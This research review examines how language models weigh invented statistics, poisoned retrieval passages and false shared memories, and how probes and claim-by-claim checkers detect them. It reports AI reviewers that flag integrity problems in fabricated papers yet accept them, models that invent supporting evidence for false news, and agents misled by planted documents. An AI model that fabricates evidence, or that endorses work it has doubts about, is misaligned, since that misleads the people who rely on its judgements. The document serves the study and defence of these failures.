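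AI reviewers of scientific papers can also notice problems without acting on them. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place, using tricks such as precise p-values and tidy error bars. Three other OpenAI models reviewed the papers and accepted up to 82% of them. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a score high enough for acceptance.

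### Telling the models what to check

Pradhan and Goley added instructions to the prompt. Asking the models to think critically about all the sources made little difference. Asking them to check that each source's statistics were consistent reduced trust in the impossible figures, but in most models it reduced trust in valid figures about as much.

The most specific instruction was a checklist. The model had to check whether the reported precision matched the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded known limits and whether the method suited the study. The table shows the SPI before and after adding the checklist, for chats with the analyst alone.

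| Model | Valid, before | Valid, after | Impossible, before | Impossible, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. It therefore helped the models tell good figures from bad ones, though often with serious drawbacks. Pradhan and Goley conclude that it produced "blanket skepticism". That description fits Sonnet best, since it lost much of its trust in valid statistics too, but Qwen and OLMo came to trust both kinds more. The checklist also isn't a practical defence, because it names the types of error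 that they had planted.

### Looking inside the models

At each layer, a model represents the text as thousands of numbers. A *linear probe* is a classifier that distinguishes two kinds of prompt using a weighted sum of those numbers. Its score is 1 if it always ranks them correctly, 0.5 if it does no better than chance, and 0 if it always ranks them backwards.

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on one subject, such as retention, and tested them on another. A probe that still works is detecting something the two subjects share. Probes for whether the method suited the task transferred well, with average scores of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes for whether the statistics were valid averaged only 0.52 and 0.56 in the four-source chats. When the models were given only the analyst's message, the reported averages for these probes were 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley infer that the models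 represent whether a figure is valid, but that this signal is suppressed when they combine sources.

The averages for the message alone are misleading, however, because they count a completely backwards probe as a perfect one. A probe trained on public health and tested on retention scored 0.00, which went into the average as 1.00. Without that adjustment, the averages are about 0.40 in Qwen and 0.46 in OLMo, slightly worse than chance. The probes transferred in the right direction only between retention and marketing, whose impossible versions both contain p-values with long strings of zeros, so they may have learned to detect the zeros. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes cases where classifiers that see only a statement's wording score well below chance because a cue they learned from one dataset points the wrong way in another.

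The information about the interval is also still present in the chats. A probe trained and tested on retention alone scored 0.995 in OLMo. The models seem to lack a signal for "this statistic is impossible" that works across subjects.

Other experiments show that a failed probe is weak evidence of missing information. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model to tell the truth to allies and lie to rivals. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, but one trained on both scored 1.000. Context can also change where a model represents truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) found that adding context rotated the direction separating true from false answers by almost 90 degrees in early layers.

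Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a probe separated real entities from fake ones without error, but changing the model's activity along the same direction barely affected its behavior. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a probe that distinguished dangerous medical cases from harmless ones with a score of 0.98, while the model identified only 45% of the dangerous ones in its own answers.

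*Causal tracing* tests directly whether part of a prompt influences the answer. Pradhan and Goley added random noise to the model's representation of the analyst's method and statistics, which changed its estimate. They then restored the original values at one layer and one part of the text at a time, and measured how much of the original estimate returned. In Qwen, restoring the values for the method and statistics had a large effect in the earlier layers. The results were almost identical for valid and impossible statistics. When most of the other sources agreed with the analyst, the words about the method and statistics had almost no effect.

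This shows that the description of the analysis influences Qwen's estimate and isn't merely present in its representations. But Pradhan and Goley made Qwen answer without written reasoning. Working out how wide an interval should be takes several steps, so the test couldn't detect a check Qwen might have made while reasoning. Qwen also gave the impossible interval more credit than Opus, Sonnet or GPT-5.4 did, and its internal workings may not resemble theirs.

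The tendency appears early in training. Pradhan and Goley compared four versions of OLMo, from its first round of instruction training to its last round of reinforcement learning. The gap in SPI between sound and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. Pradhan and Goley suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to reason from the numbers in a problem without checking them.

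### What an impossible interval should cost the analyst

A defender of the models could reply that the analyst may simply have misreported the interval. The 2,400 accounts would still be the best evidence in the chat, better than a partner's hunch, and a reader who dismissed the whole message because of a typing error would be ignoring them.

Research gives this reply some support. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used a computer program to check over 250,000 p-values. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one p-value that didn't match the other reported figures, and one in eight had a mismatch that may have changed the conclusion. *The GRIM Test* found averages that were impossible for the stated sample size in 36 of 71 psychology papers. The researchers obtained the data for nine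 papers and confirmed a reporting error in all nine, but only three needed extensive corrections. Those nine may be better than average, since authors with something to hide are less likely to share their data.

How much trust the analyst should lose depends on how often such errors come from invented results. Suppose one analyst in 20 invents results, and those analysts are 20 times as likely as honest ones to report an impossible interval. Seeing one raises the probability that this analyst invented the result from 5% to 51%. If dishonest analysts are only five times as likely to report one, the probability rises to 21%, and a reader could reasonably keep relying on the analyst more than on the partner.

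But even a charitable reader has no reason to trust the analyst more because of the impossible interval. The version with only a method describes the same work and contains no visible error. Even if the reader is sure that the interval is a typing mistake, including it gives no further reason for trust. Haiku, Qwen and OLMo still gave the interval extra weight, so their failure on the retention chats doesn't depend on how forgiving a reader should be.

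The analyst has no track record, only an unverified description of careful work, so this failure isn't laundering. The description is some evidence that the work was done, since people who have done an analysis can usually describe it better than people who haven't, but it is much easier to fake than nineteen correct facts about a drug.

Language models can produce large amounts of such material. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, had GPT-4.1 invent evidence for false news claims and rewrite it until it no longer conflicted with well-known facts. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5's average belief in the subtlest false claims was 1.94 with no evidence, 3.57 with evidence after one round of rewriting and 3.91 after three. More rewriting made the evidence more persuasive, although all of it was still invented. Some increase over the score with no evidence is reasonable, since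 a reader who can't check a piece of evidence shouldn't ignore it completely.

The workplace chats also contain a few hints of a real track record. Some messages end with an extra sentence, usually one that reveals a conflict of interest. But in one version of the public health chat, the analyst adds that the same model predicted the spring surge two weeks before the state's surveillance system detected it. In another, the state admits that its network detected an earlier wave two weeks late. Pradhan and Goley don't report the effect of these sentences separately, but all the extra sentences together changed the SPI by an average of only 0.02, compared with a gain of 0.45 from describing a sound method with valid statistics. The models may have given an analyst's past success much less weight than a good description of the method, but the average combines sentences that should raise trust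 with others that should lower it. Varying only the analyst's past accuracy, as Guan did with the forecasters, would show how much it matters.

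## One false statement in an otherwise accurate passage

Many retrieval tests resemble the drug page from the first section more closely than Pradhan and Goley's workplace chats do. Researchers change a fact in a true passage and measure how often a model repeats the false version. It is harder to tell whether the accurate statements make the model more likely to repeat the false one, because the tests rarely vary them.

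An early example, *ClashEval* (2024), compared questions where only the model's own answer was right with questions where only the supplied text was right.

| Model | Gave up a right answer for the text's wrong one | Gave up a wrong answer for the text's right one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

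All five models gave up right answers less readily than wrong ones, probably because models tend to be more confident when they are right. A model that simply deferred to the text would have similar figures in both columns. Claude Opus accepted corrections as often as GPT-4o but adopted errors half as often. These are old models, and the table can't show whether accurate sentences near the error made any difference.

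### Four ways to alter a true passage

In *MIRAGE*, Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 766 questions that need long answers, such as requests for biographies. They collected web search results for each question and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them. Each rewritten passage had to stay on topic and sound neutral, but contain at least one checkable error. The rewrites used four kinds of edit in roughly equal numbers.

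| Kind of edit | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Changes one checkable fact | The International Criminal Court sits in Geneva (really The Hague) |
| Conflicting | Contradicts a key claim | Countries signed the UN Charter in Los Angeles in 1950 (really San Francisco in 1945) |
| Misleading | Frames the facts to suggest a wrong conclusion | The hacker Kevin Mitnick served three years after an arrest for "minor offenses" (really five years, for fraud and illegal interception) |
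| Fabricated | Invents details | Three yachts race for the America's Cup trophy, the "Silver Cup" (really two yachts, and the "Auld Mug") |

Only the first kind reliably leaves one false statement in an otherwise accurate passage. The rewriting model had to keep 50% to 80% of the words, and it often changed several facts at once. The UN Charter passage has two wrong dates as well as the wrong city. Misleading edits weren't supposed to invent facts, but the Mitnick passage also gives the wrong year of death and the wrong crimes. The examples are only a sentence or two long, so some altered passages contain about as many false details as true ones.

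The models answered each question from 20 passages. In the clean condition all 20 were originals, in the mixed condition half were altered, and in the polluted condition all 20 were altered. A program scored each answer by splitting it into claims and checking each one with a separate web search, so the altered passages couldn't affect the scoring. Answers with many supported claims and few unsupported ones scored higher, out of a possible 100.

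| Model | No passages | Clean | Mixed | Polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 | 54.4 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6 | 70.6 | 41.7 | 25.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7 | 82.2 | 45.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.7 | 72.1 | 46.6 | 30.9 |

Even with ten intact passages, every model scored 16 to 27 points lower than with no passages. The models were therefore repeating errors on subjects where they would often have been right on their own.

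These losses are weaker evidence about the effect of a single false statement. Eletter and colleagues report the four kinds of edit together, so the one-fact changes have no separate score. The rewriting model also saw the question, and probably altered the facts needed to answer it. And "mixed" refers to the share of altered passages, so moving from mixed to polluted adds altered passages without changing how many true statements surround each false one.

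### Checking the passages against one another

Eletter and colleagues' defence, also called MIRAGE, relies on the idea that true claims tend to recur across sources while errors contradict one another. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the passages into sentences and treats each sentence as a claim.
2. It pairs claims from different passages that share most of their words. A small model trained to compare sentences then judges whether the two claims support or contradict each other.
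3. For the eight claims most relevant to the question, it searches again with added words such as "myth" and "correction", to find evidence against them.
4. It scores every claim and drops those whose contradictions outweigh their score and support.
5. It decides whether to use the passages at all. If more than 98% of the links between the remaining claims are contradictions, or if the claims all come from one website, the model answers from memory.

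A claim's score is log(1 + n) + 0.5t + 0.3r, where n is the number of claims that support it, t is a trust rating for the website and r is the passage's relevance to the question. The website's trust rating therefore affects the score, but agreement from one other passage affects it more. The first supporting claim adds 0.69, while a claim from Wikipedia (trust rating 0.9) scores only 0.35 higher than the same claim from a discussion forum (0.2).

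With this defence, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 53.9 to 83.4 in the mixed condition and from 39.9 to 78.0 in the polluted one. The other models reached 72 to 81 in the mixed condition and 70 to 74 in the polluted one. In the polluted condition, ten rival defences did worse than a model given no passages.

MIRAGE's recovery in the polluted condition came from rejecting the passages for every question, so that the models answered from memory, rather than from sorting true claims from false ones. The models scored slightly higher than in the ordinary test without passages, which Eletter and colleagues attribute partly to a more cautious prompt. In the mixed condition, MIRAGE used the passages for about half of the questions, and checking individual claims could help there.

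It is also unclear why MIRAGE recognised the polluted sets so reliably. Removing the contradiction rule lowered GPT-4o-mini's score in that condition by 5%, but removing the rule about websites lowered it by 27%, even though the altered passages came from the same websites as the originals. One possible explanation is that all 20 altered passages looked like a single source, because the rewriting model had instructions never to include web addresses and MIRAGE labels passages without an address "unknown". If so, MIRAGE would do worse against real misinformation, which comes with addresses.

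MIRAGE would do little to stop the hearing-loss claim. No other page mentions it, so nothing supports or contradicts it. On a commercial website its score could reach 0.55, and MIRAGE removes a claim only when contradictions outweigh its score. The claim would therefore reach the model in a list headed "Verified claims", even though no other page had confirmed it. The nineteen accurate claims on the page would help it a little, since their agreement with other pages makes MIRAGE more likely to use the passages. But the 98% limit is so lenient that the claim could also get through beside many inaccurate ones.

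### Questions the model can already answer

Some errors in long answers come from gaps in a model's knowledge. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) aimed to rule these out by first asking GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B to answer 100 questions about common misconceptions without any passages. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama about half. Yigit-Sert then repeated those questions with three passages each. The accurate passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama wrote the false ones to contradict the right answer. Yigit-Sert instructed the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

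| Passages | GPT-4o no longer correct | Llama-3.1-8B no longer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three accurate | 38% | 42% |
| Two accurate, one false | 42% | 48% |
| One accurate, two false | 46% | 58% |
| Three false | 57% | 56% |

Each model answered only about three fewer questions correctly with one false passage than with three accurate passages. Surprisingly, accurate passages alone reduced the models' correct answers by around 40% (first row).

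Many of the "lost" answers were probably cautious non-answers, perhaps because the Wikipedia passages didn't settle the question. Yigit-Sert counted an answer as wrong if it failed to state the correct fact, and she rated the wording of each answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher on average with three false passages than with three accurate ones. Since the maximum score is 2, its wrong answers with accurate passages averaged at most 0.4, so at least 60% of them must have been hedged.

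With false passages, the models made confident errors instead. One model said the human brain has about 86 billion neurons when it had no passages, but 97 billion when two of its three passages were false. The small rise in lost answers therefore understates how much the false passages changed what the models wrote.

Each passage in Yigit-Sert's experiment is a separate source, so the accurate text competes with the false text. The experiment shows how well true passages keep a model from being misled by false ones, but it doesn't test whether a source's accurate statements make its false statement more believable.

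### More accurate statements around the same claim

The most direct test would keep one false or unverifiable claim the same and vary the number of accurate statements around it. No published experiment appears to have done this.

Its results would help distinguish the explanations in the first section. Under the rule given there, if all n checked claims on a page are right, the odds that its next yes-or-no claim is true should be multiplied by n + 1. A claim that starts at a 10% probability should reach 18% after one accurate statement, 36% after four and 69% after nineteen. If the model instead defers to whatever is in the prompt, its belief in the claim should be high even without any accurate statements, and stay high as they are added.

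The closest experiments vary the number of false documents. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested AI systems that search the web and write reports. Without a misleading document, the systems never reached the false conclusions chosen for the test, but they did so 54.7% of the time with one and 58.3% of the time with five. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), AI agents accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98% of the time when five or more were.

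In both experiments, a single false document caused most of the harm. That fits deference better than a gradual build-up of trust, but neither experiment varied the accuracy of the other statements in the document. A document written to persuade may also contain arguments for the false claim.

### Claims with no accurate neighbours

If accurate statements around a false claim make it believable, models should believe the claim much less often without them. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic. Before each question, a short assertion attributed one of the answers to the user or to a document. The assertion had no passage of accurate facts around it.

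Most of the models readily accepted both correct and incorrect claims. In one comparison, models that had answered correctly on their own kept their answer 31% of the time when a brief claim attributed to a document contradicted it, even though the document had no track record. They kept it 41% of the time when the user contradicted it. Models that had answered incorrectly adopted the correct answer 90% of the time when it came from a document and 87% of the time when it came from the user.

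Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, strengthened this preference. In the Llama family, the user's influence was 1.19 times the document's before post-training and 0.85 times afterwards. Many of these models are small and none is recent, but Shapira and colleagues found the same preference for outside sources in newer models, even when a model had already committed to an answer.

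Models defer to a false claim even more when they have no information that contradicts it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, invented all the facts in their scenarios, so no model could check them against its training. Six AI agents recorded beliefs in a shared memory, and another model then answered a question using only that memory. When the memory held one false belief and no competing true one, the answering model asserted the falsehood 97% to 99% of the time. The rate was 97% for Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the four models.

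The model had no other information and declined to answer whenever the memory was empty, so this is hardly a fault. But it matters for altered passages, because replacing a fact usually removes the true version. The model can then check the false version only against its own knowledge, and it has none about an unverifiable claim. If it already repeats such claims 97% of the time, the accurate statements around them can barely increase the rate.

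The model repeated the falsehood much less often when it also had a true belief to draw on. In 160 such cases, it gave only the false answer 15% of the time and both answers another 29%. Claude Opus 5 mentioned the falsehood in 16% of its cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 60%. When there were three or more false beliefs and one true one, the model gave only the false answer 42% of the time. In all these cases an authoritative source later confirmed the truth, so an ordinary correction might help less.

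Models are much more cautious when asked whether a claim is true. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) had models judge claims in reports about invented people. After one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims and phi4 accepted 21%. They accepted true claims at nearly the same rates, as they should when they can't check either kind. Three copies of the report raised the rates to 71% and 90%. When "unsure" was an option, Gemini Pro chose it for 89% of the false claims after one report and accepted the other 11%.

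A model may therefore repeat an unverifiable claim in an answer even if it would not judge the claim true when asked. Most altered-passage tests score the answer, which is what users see. But only the rate at which the model judges the claim true, or the probability it assigns to the claim, starts low enough for accurate surrounding statements to raise it.

### Influence without evidence

Text can also make a model more likely to accept a false claim without stating the claim or vouching for its source. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked five open models to accept or reject nine false claims about wind energy and nine related true ones. Some prompts began with a passage about an activity outside wind energy. These passages raised acceptance of the false claims from 13.7% to 28.2%, while acceptance of the true ones stayed at about 89%.

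The passages were more relevant than that description suggests. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the false claim was that the oil in wind-turbine gearboxes needs changing every 500 hours, and the passage described a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent, complete changes of lubricating fluid. The passage doesn't mention turbines, but a reader who knew little about them might take it as a weak hint that the claim is true. It gives much less support to the related true claim, that geared turbines need lubricating oil. Acceptance of the true claim was also probably high to begin with, which left little room for an increase. So the experiment doesn't show that unrelated text favours falsehoods in general.

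Still, the effect was larger than the evidence justified. The odds of accepting a false claim rose by a factor of about 2.5, which would be appropriate if the source were right 71% of the time, but a sawmill's maintenance notes are much weaker evidence than that about wind turbines.

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked models to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, and added irrelevant customer reviews, about things like packaging and labels, to some of the prompts. Reviews that praised the wrong product raised its probability of being chosen by 19 percentage points, and reviews that criticised it raised the probability by 17, so mentioning a product mattered far more than what the reviews said about it.

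Accurate sentences in an altered passage could have a similar effect. Several true statements about the International Criminal Court might make a model more likely to accept another statement about it, simply by keeping attention on the court. If so, false statements about the court would have the same effect.

### Errors the model doesn't notice

A model may also repeat a false statement because it never checks whether the statement is true. Most models could identify at least some flaws in impossible statistics when asked for a review, but they rarely mentioned them otherwise. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) found similar oversights in much longer texts.

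Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 machine-learning papers, fewer than three per paper on average. One edit changed a "2.25×" speed-up in the abstract to "2.5×". The evidence against each error remained elsewhere in the paper, so a careful reader could catch the error without outside knowledge. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers. They found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to check the abstract, results, tables and figures against one another.

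The instruction nearly doubled detection, so the models could find some of the errors they had missed without it. But they still missed 78% of the errors, and neither model noticed any reversed trends in an ordinary review. Reviews are also selective, so a model may not mention a figure even if it doesn't believe it.

Respect for the authors is an unlikely explanation, judging by Alharbi's test of reputation. He attributed some papers to authors at highly ranked universities and others to authors at obscure, invented ones. Neither review scores nor error detection changed noticeably. However, an affiliation isn't the same as a track record, and newer models may find more errors and respond differently to authors.

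Errors can also be harder for a language model to detect in a longer text. In *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o compared pairs of long answers that differed only in a few inserted statements, which were correct in one answer and false in the other. The answers ranged from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), with one insertion per 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o chose the correct version less often as the answers grew longer, even though the longer false versions contained more errors. It did worst when the errors were near the middle.

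Because the proportion of false statements stayed the same, a reader who judged each text by its accuracy would have had no reason to trust the longer ones more. The decline therefore suggests missed errors. Adding accurate statements around a false claim can also produce an ambiguous result. If acceptance rises, the model may trust the source more, or the extra text may only have made the false claim harder to notice. The comparison described in the first section avoids this ambiguity by keeping the length fixed.

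### Attributing the error to accurate neighbours

An altered-passage test compares a model's answers on two passages that differ in one fact, so any difference between the answers must come from that fact. The test can measure how much a false statement harms the answers when the rest of the passage is accurate, but it can't show what the rest of the passage contributed, because that text is the same in both versions.

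Other experiments suggest that the surrounding accurate statements could add little to a model's acceptance of the false one. If a brief, unsupported assertion already overturns about seven in ten correct answers, adding accurate statements could overturn at most another three in ten on the same questions. Some of that increase might occur because the model attends to the subject or misses the error, and some might be justified by the source's accuracy. But accurate statements could matter more in recent models that resist unsupported assertions.

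A better test could use a program like the one behind MIRAGE to keep the sentence that places the court in Geneva and alter the facts around it. This would show whether models believe the false claim less when the statements around it are also false. However, most models probably know where the court is and may reject Geneva whatever else the passage says. A detail they are unlikely to know, such as the number of courtrooms in the building, would work better.

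## Checking a text claim by claim

Claim decomposition is an obvious defence against laundering, because a program given only the sentence "The International Criminal Court sits in Geneva" can't rate it more highly for the accurate sentences around it. But those sentences can still influence the result, depending on where the system splits the text, which evidence it uses for each statement and how it combines the verdicts.

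### From a paragraph to a verdict

Suppose a web page contains this passage about a fictional blood-pressure drug: "Morvasil is a remarkable medicine. Regulators approved it in 1998, and it lowers blood pressure and slows hearing loss." A typical system checks the passage in six steps.

1. It selects the statements that evidence could settle, and discards "Morvasil is a remarkable medicine" as an opinion.
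2. It splits the rest into "Regulators approved it in 1998", "It lowers blood pressure" and "It slows hearing loss".
3. It restores lost context, here by replacing "it" with "Morvasil".
4. It searches for evidence about each statement.
5. It judges each statement against that evidence. The official label supports the first two, and nothing supports or contradicts the third.
6. It combines the verdicts. Depending on the rule, the passage comes out as 67% supported, 100% supported, undecided or not supported.

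FActScore (Min et al., 2023) was an early system of this kind. It split biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", checked them against Wikipedia and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) report in *MiniCheck* that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 such facts, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements. They trained a small model to make these judgements almost as accurately as GPT-4 at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

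Later work focused more on the first three steps. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, built an extraction program called Claimify. If a sentence is ambiguous and the surrounding text doesn't settle its meaning, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear claims in it. Their example is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies made progress in both fields or that each made progress in one.

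When Claimify extracted claims from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers, 99% of the claims followed from the original text, and together they covered 88% of its checkable details. Claims from a rival method, VeriScore, followed from the text just as often but covered only 56% of those details. Low coverage matters because a false detail that the method misses can't lower the text's score.

### A false part in a mostly true sentence

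The best argument for splitting a sentence into separate claims is that a judge may accept the whole sentence because most of it is true. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, give the example of a sentence about APOE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. It says that APOE4 in lab-grown neurons increases production of one protein, increases a chemical change in another and causes a type of neuron to degenerate. Tran and colleagues treat the first two claims as true and the third as false. A version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained for fact-checking accepted the whole sentence, but rejected the third claim when it judged each one separately.

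The example's labels seem to be reversed. In published experiments, neurons with APOE4 did degenerate, so the part labeled false is probably true. The example shows that splitting can change a verdict, but not that the new verdict was correct.

Tang and colleagues give a cleaner example, a one-sentence summary of an interview. According to the summary, some airlines say they can't control things like the weather and labour disputes, and experts disagree. The summary contains four claims, since the airlines and the experts each take a position on weather and on labour. Three are correct, but the fourth is wrong because the expert in the interview agreed with the airlines about the weather.

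A mostly accurate sentence with one false part can still pass after it is split. Tran and colleagues describe two rules for combining the parts, in different places. Under majority vote, the sentence would pass because most of its parts are supported. It would fail only under their other rule, which counts the whole sentence as refuted if any part is.

They compared accuracy with and without splitting on five sets of claims, and also tried splitting with FActScore's instructions.

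| Claims | Judged whole | Split by CREDENCE | Split with FActScore's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (short factual claims) | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth (health) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

The most striking result is the 26-point gain on SciFact, which Tran and colleagues attribute mainly to exposing false parts that true parts had hidden. They don't count how often this happened, but they report that 12% of SciFact's 188 claims join two or more assertions with a word such as "and". That is about 23 claims, though a 26-point gain means about 48 more correct answers. Hidden errors could therefore explain less than half of the gain, unless many other claims combine assertions in less obvious ways.

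Splitting claims may have raised the score only by making the judge stricter. A rule that rejects a claim when any part fails will produce more rejections, and more rejections mean a higher score on this set because 124 of the 188 claims are false. A program that rejected every claim would score 66%, well above the 54% for judging claims whole. Separate results for true and false claims would show whether splitting made the judge more accurate or only stricter.

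Hobbs and Hinson (2026) do report separate results in *GauntletScore*. They tested a checker, sold by their company, that asks several models about each part of a claim. One of their datasets pairs long news articles with multi-sentence summaries. Of the 558 summaries, 57 contained something the article didn't support, typically one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate text.

A commercial model that read each summary as a whole caught 21 of the 57, and GauntletScore caught 33. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 summaries that the commercial model got wrong, eight of them because it read one sentence at a time. The errors it caught included two sides swapped and a wrong time.

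The single model therefore missed 63% of the faulty summaries, compared with an average of 33% of unsupported claims across all eleven datasets. We would expect this if accurate sentences help a false one go undetected. It doesn't show that the model trusted the false detail because the other sentences were accurate, since one error is also easier to overlook in a longer text.

Splitting may not account for all of the improvement either, because GauntletScore also combines several models' answers. A third model that read the summaries whole did nearly as well on a sample, with a balanced accuracy of 75.0% against GauntletScore's 77.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected.

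### When splitting doesn't help

Splitting each claim into its facts, typically two to four, barely improved GPT-4's accuracy when Tang and colleagues tested it on ten datasets of claims paired with documents. They accepted a claim only if the document supported all of its facts. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of the test nearly doubled, from $107 to $212. Among seven smaller checkers, the change in balanced accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2.

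So GPT-4 could generally check a few facts at once. But most of the claims were only a sentence long, so the result may not extend to a page with twenty claims. Tang and colleagues also supplied the documents in advance. They note that splitting a claim may still be necessary to *find* evidence, even if a model can judge the whole claim once it has the right document.

Models newer than GPT-4 don't seem to gain much more. On an expanded version of the same benchmark, GauntletScore beat two of its three models used alone by about two points and was not significantly different from the third. It caught more unsupported claims than the first model alone (77% compared with 67%) but accepted fewer supported ones (82% compared with 89%).

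Splitting a text into claims can introduce errors, as Hu, Long and Wang showed in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024). The main ones are fragments that are too small and fragments that have lost their context, according to Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). Both can cause mistakes in the search for evidence and in the judge's verdict.

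Magomere and colleagues trained a small model to split text into fragments, rewarding it when a separate checker reached the right verdict from those fragments. They compared the model with earlier methods by macro-F1 score.

| Method | Average number of fragments | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| Magomere and colleagues' model | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5 |

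The methods that split text into the fewest and the most fragments did worst, although DyDecomp also used a different checker. On long Copilot answers, FActScore and two versions of VeriScore had a balanced accuracy of 50% to 52%, where guessing would give 50%. They produced between 21 and 73 fragments per answer, which gave them many chances to make a mistake.

### Matching the evidence to the parts

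Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suspected that some experiments find large gains and others none because of how the evidence is arranged. They collected 399 complex rumours that people had posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, along with news articles from within two days of each event. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 parts. Human annotators then labelled each part true, false or unverified and highlighted the sentences that justified the label.

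Akhter and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B whether each rumour was true or false, and varied what it received.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 56.4 |
| Parts with correct labels, each followed by all the evidence | 58.7 |
| Parts with correct labels, each followed by its own evidence | 62.7 |
| Parts without labels, each followed by all the evidence | 58.1 |
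| Parts without labels, each followed by its own evidence | 54.9 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, each followed by its own evidence | 59.6 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, each followed by all the evidence | 43.4 |

Splitting clearly helped only in the third row, where people had already found the relevant sentences and judged every part. Even then the score was only 62.7, so the model had trouble combining correct verdicts on the parts.

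The last row is closest to an ordinary automated system, which has to label the parts itself and has no human highlights. It scored 13 points lower than judging the rumour whole, though the comparison is rough because the rows with the model's own labels may cover only about a fifth of the data. One possible reason for the lower score is that a model given all the evidence treats support for one part as support for another. If so, the accurate parts would still make the false one seem supported, even after the rumour is split.

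Akhter and colleagues also tested two other collections, without labels or matched evidence. Splitting lowered the score from 73.7 to 72.5 on COVID-19 claims, a change too small to be reliable, and from 75.5 to 68.8 on claims from many subjects.

Their figures don't clearly support their conclusion that a cautious judge, which labels a part unverified when in doubt, does less damage than one that commits to wrong answers. A second, more cautious model labeled 35% of parts unverified, compared with 16% for Qwen, but the final scores were similar whichever model supplied the labels. The second model also detected only 4% of the false parts, compared with Qwen's 31%, so it would be little use against a false claim in a mostly accurate source.

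### What splitting loses

Evidence about something else can wrongly confirm or refute a fragment. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss the fragment "Miller has been described as an architect", which comes from a sentence calling Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search might find a building designer named Miller, which would confirm the fragment for the wrong reason. If John Smith defended government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, evidence that he opposes regulation of AI could wrongly refute the fragment "John Smith supports government regulations".

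To measure how often missing context affected the verdict, Metropolitansky and Larson added as much context as possible to each extracted claim, searched again and compared the verdicts. For all four extraction methods, and with both Google and Bing, the verdict changed for 11% to 14% of the claims.

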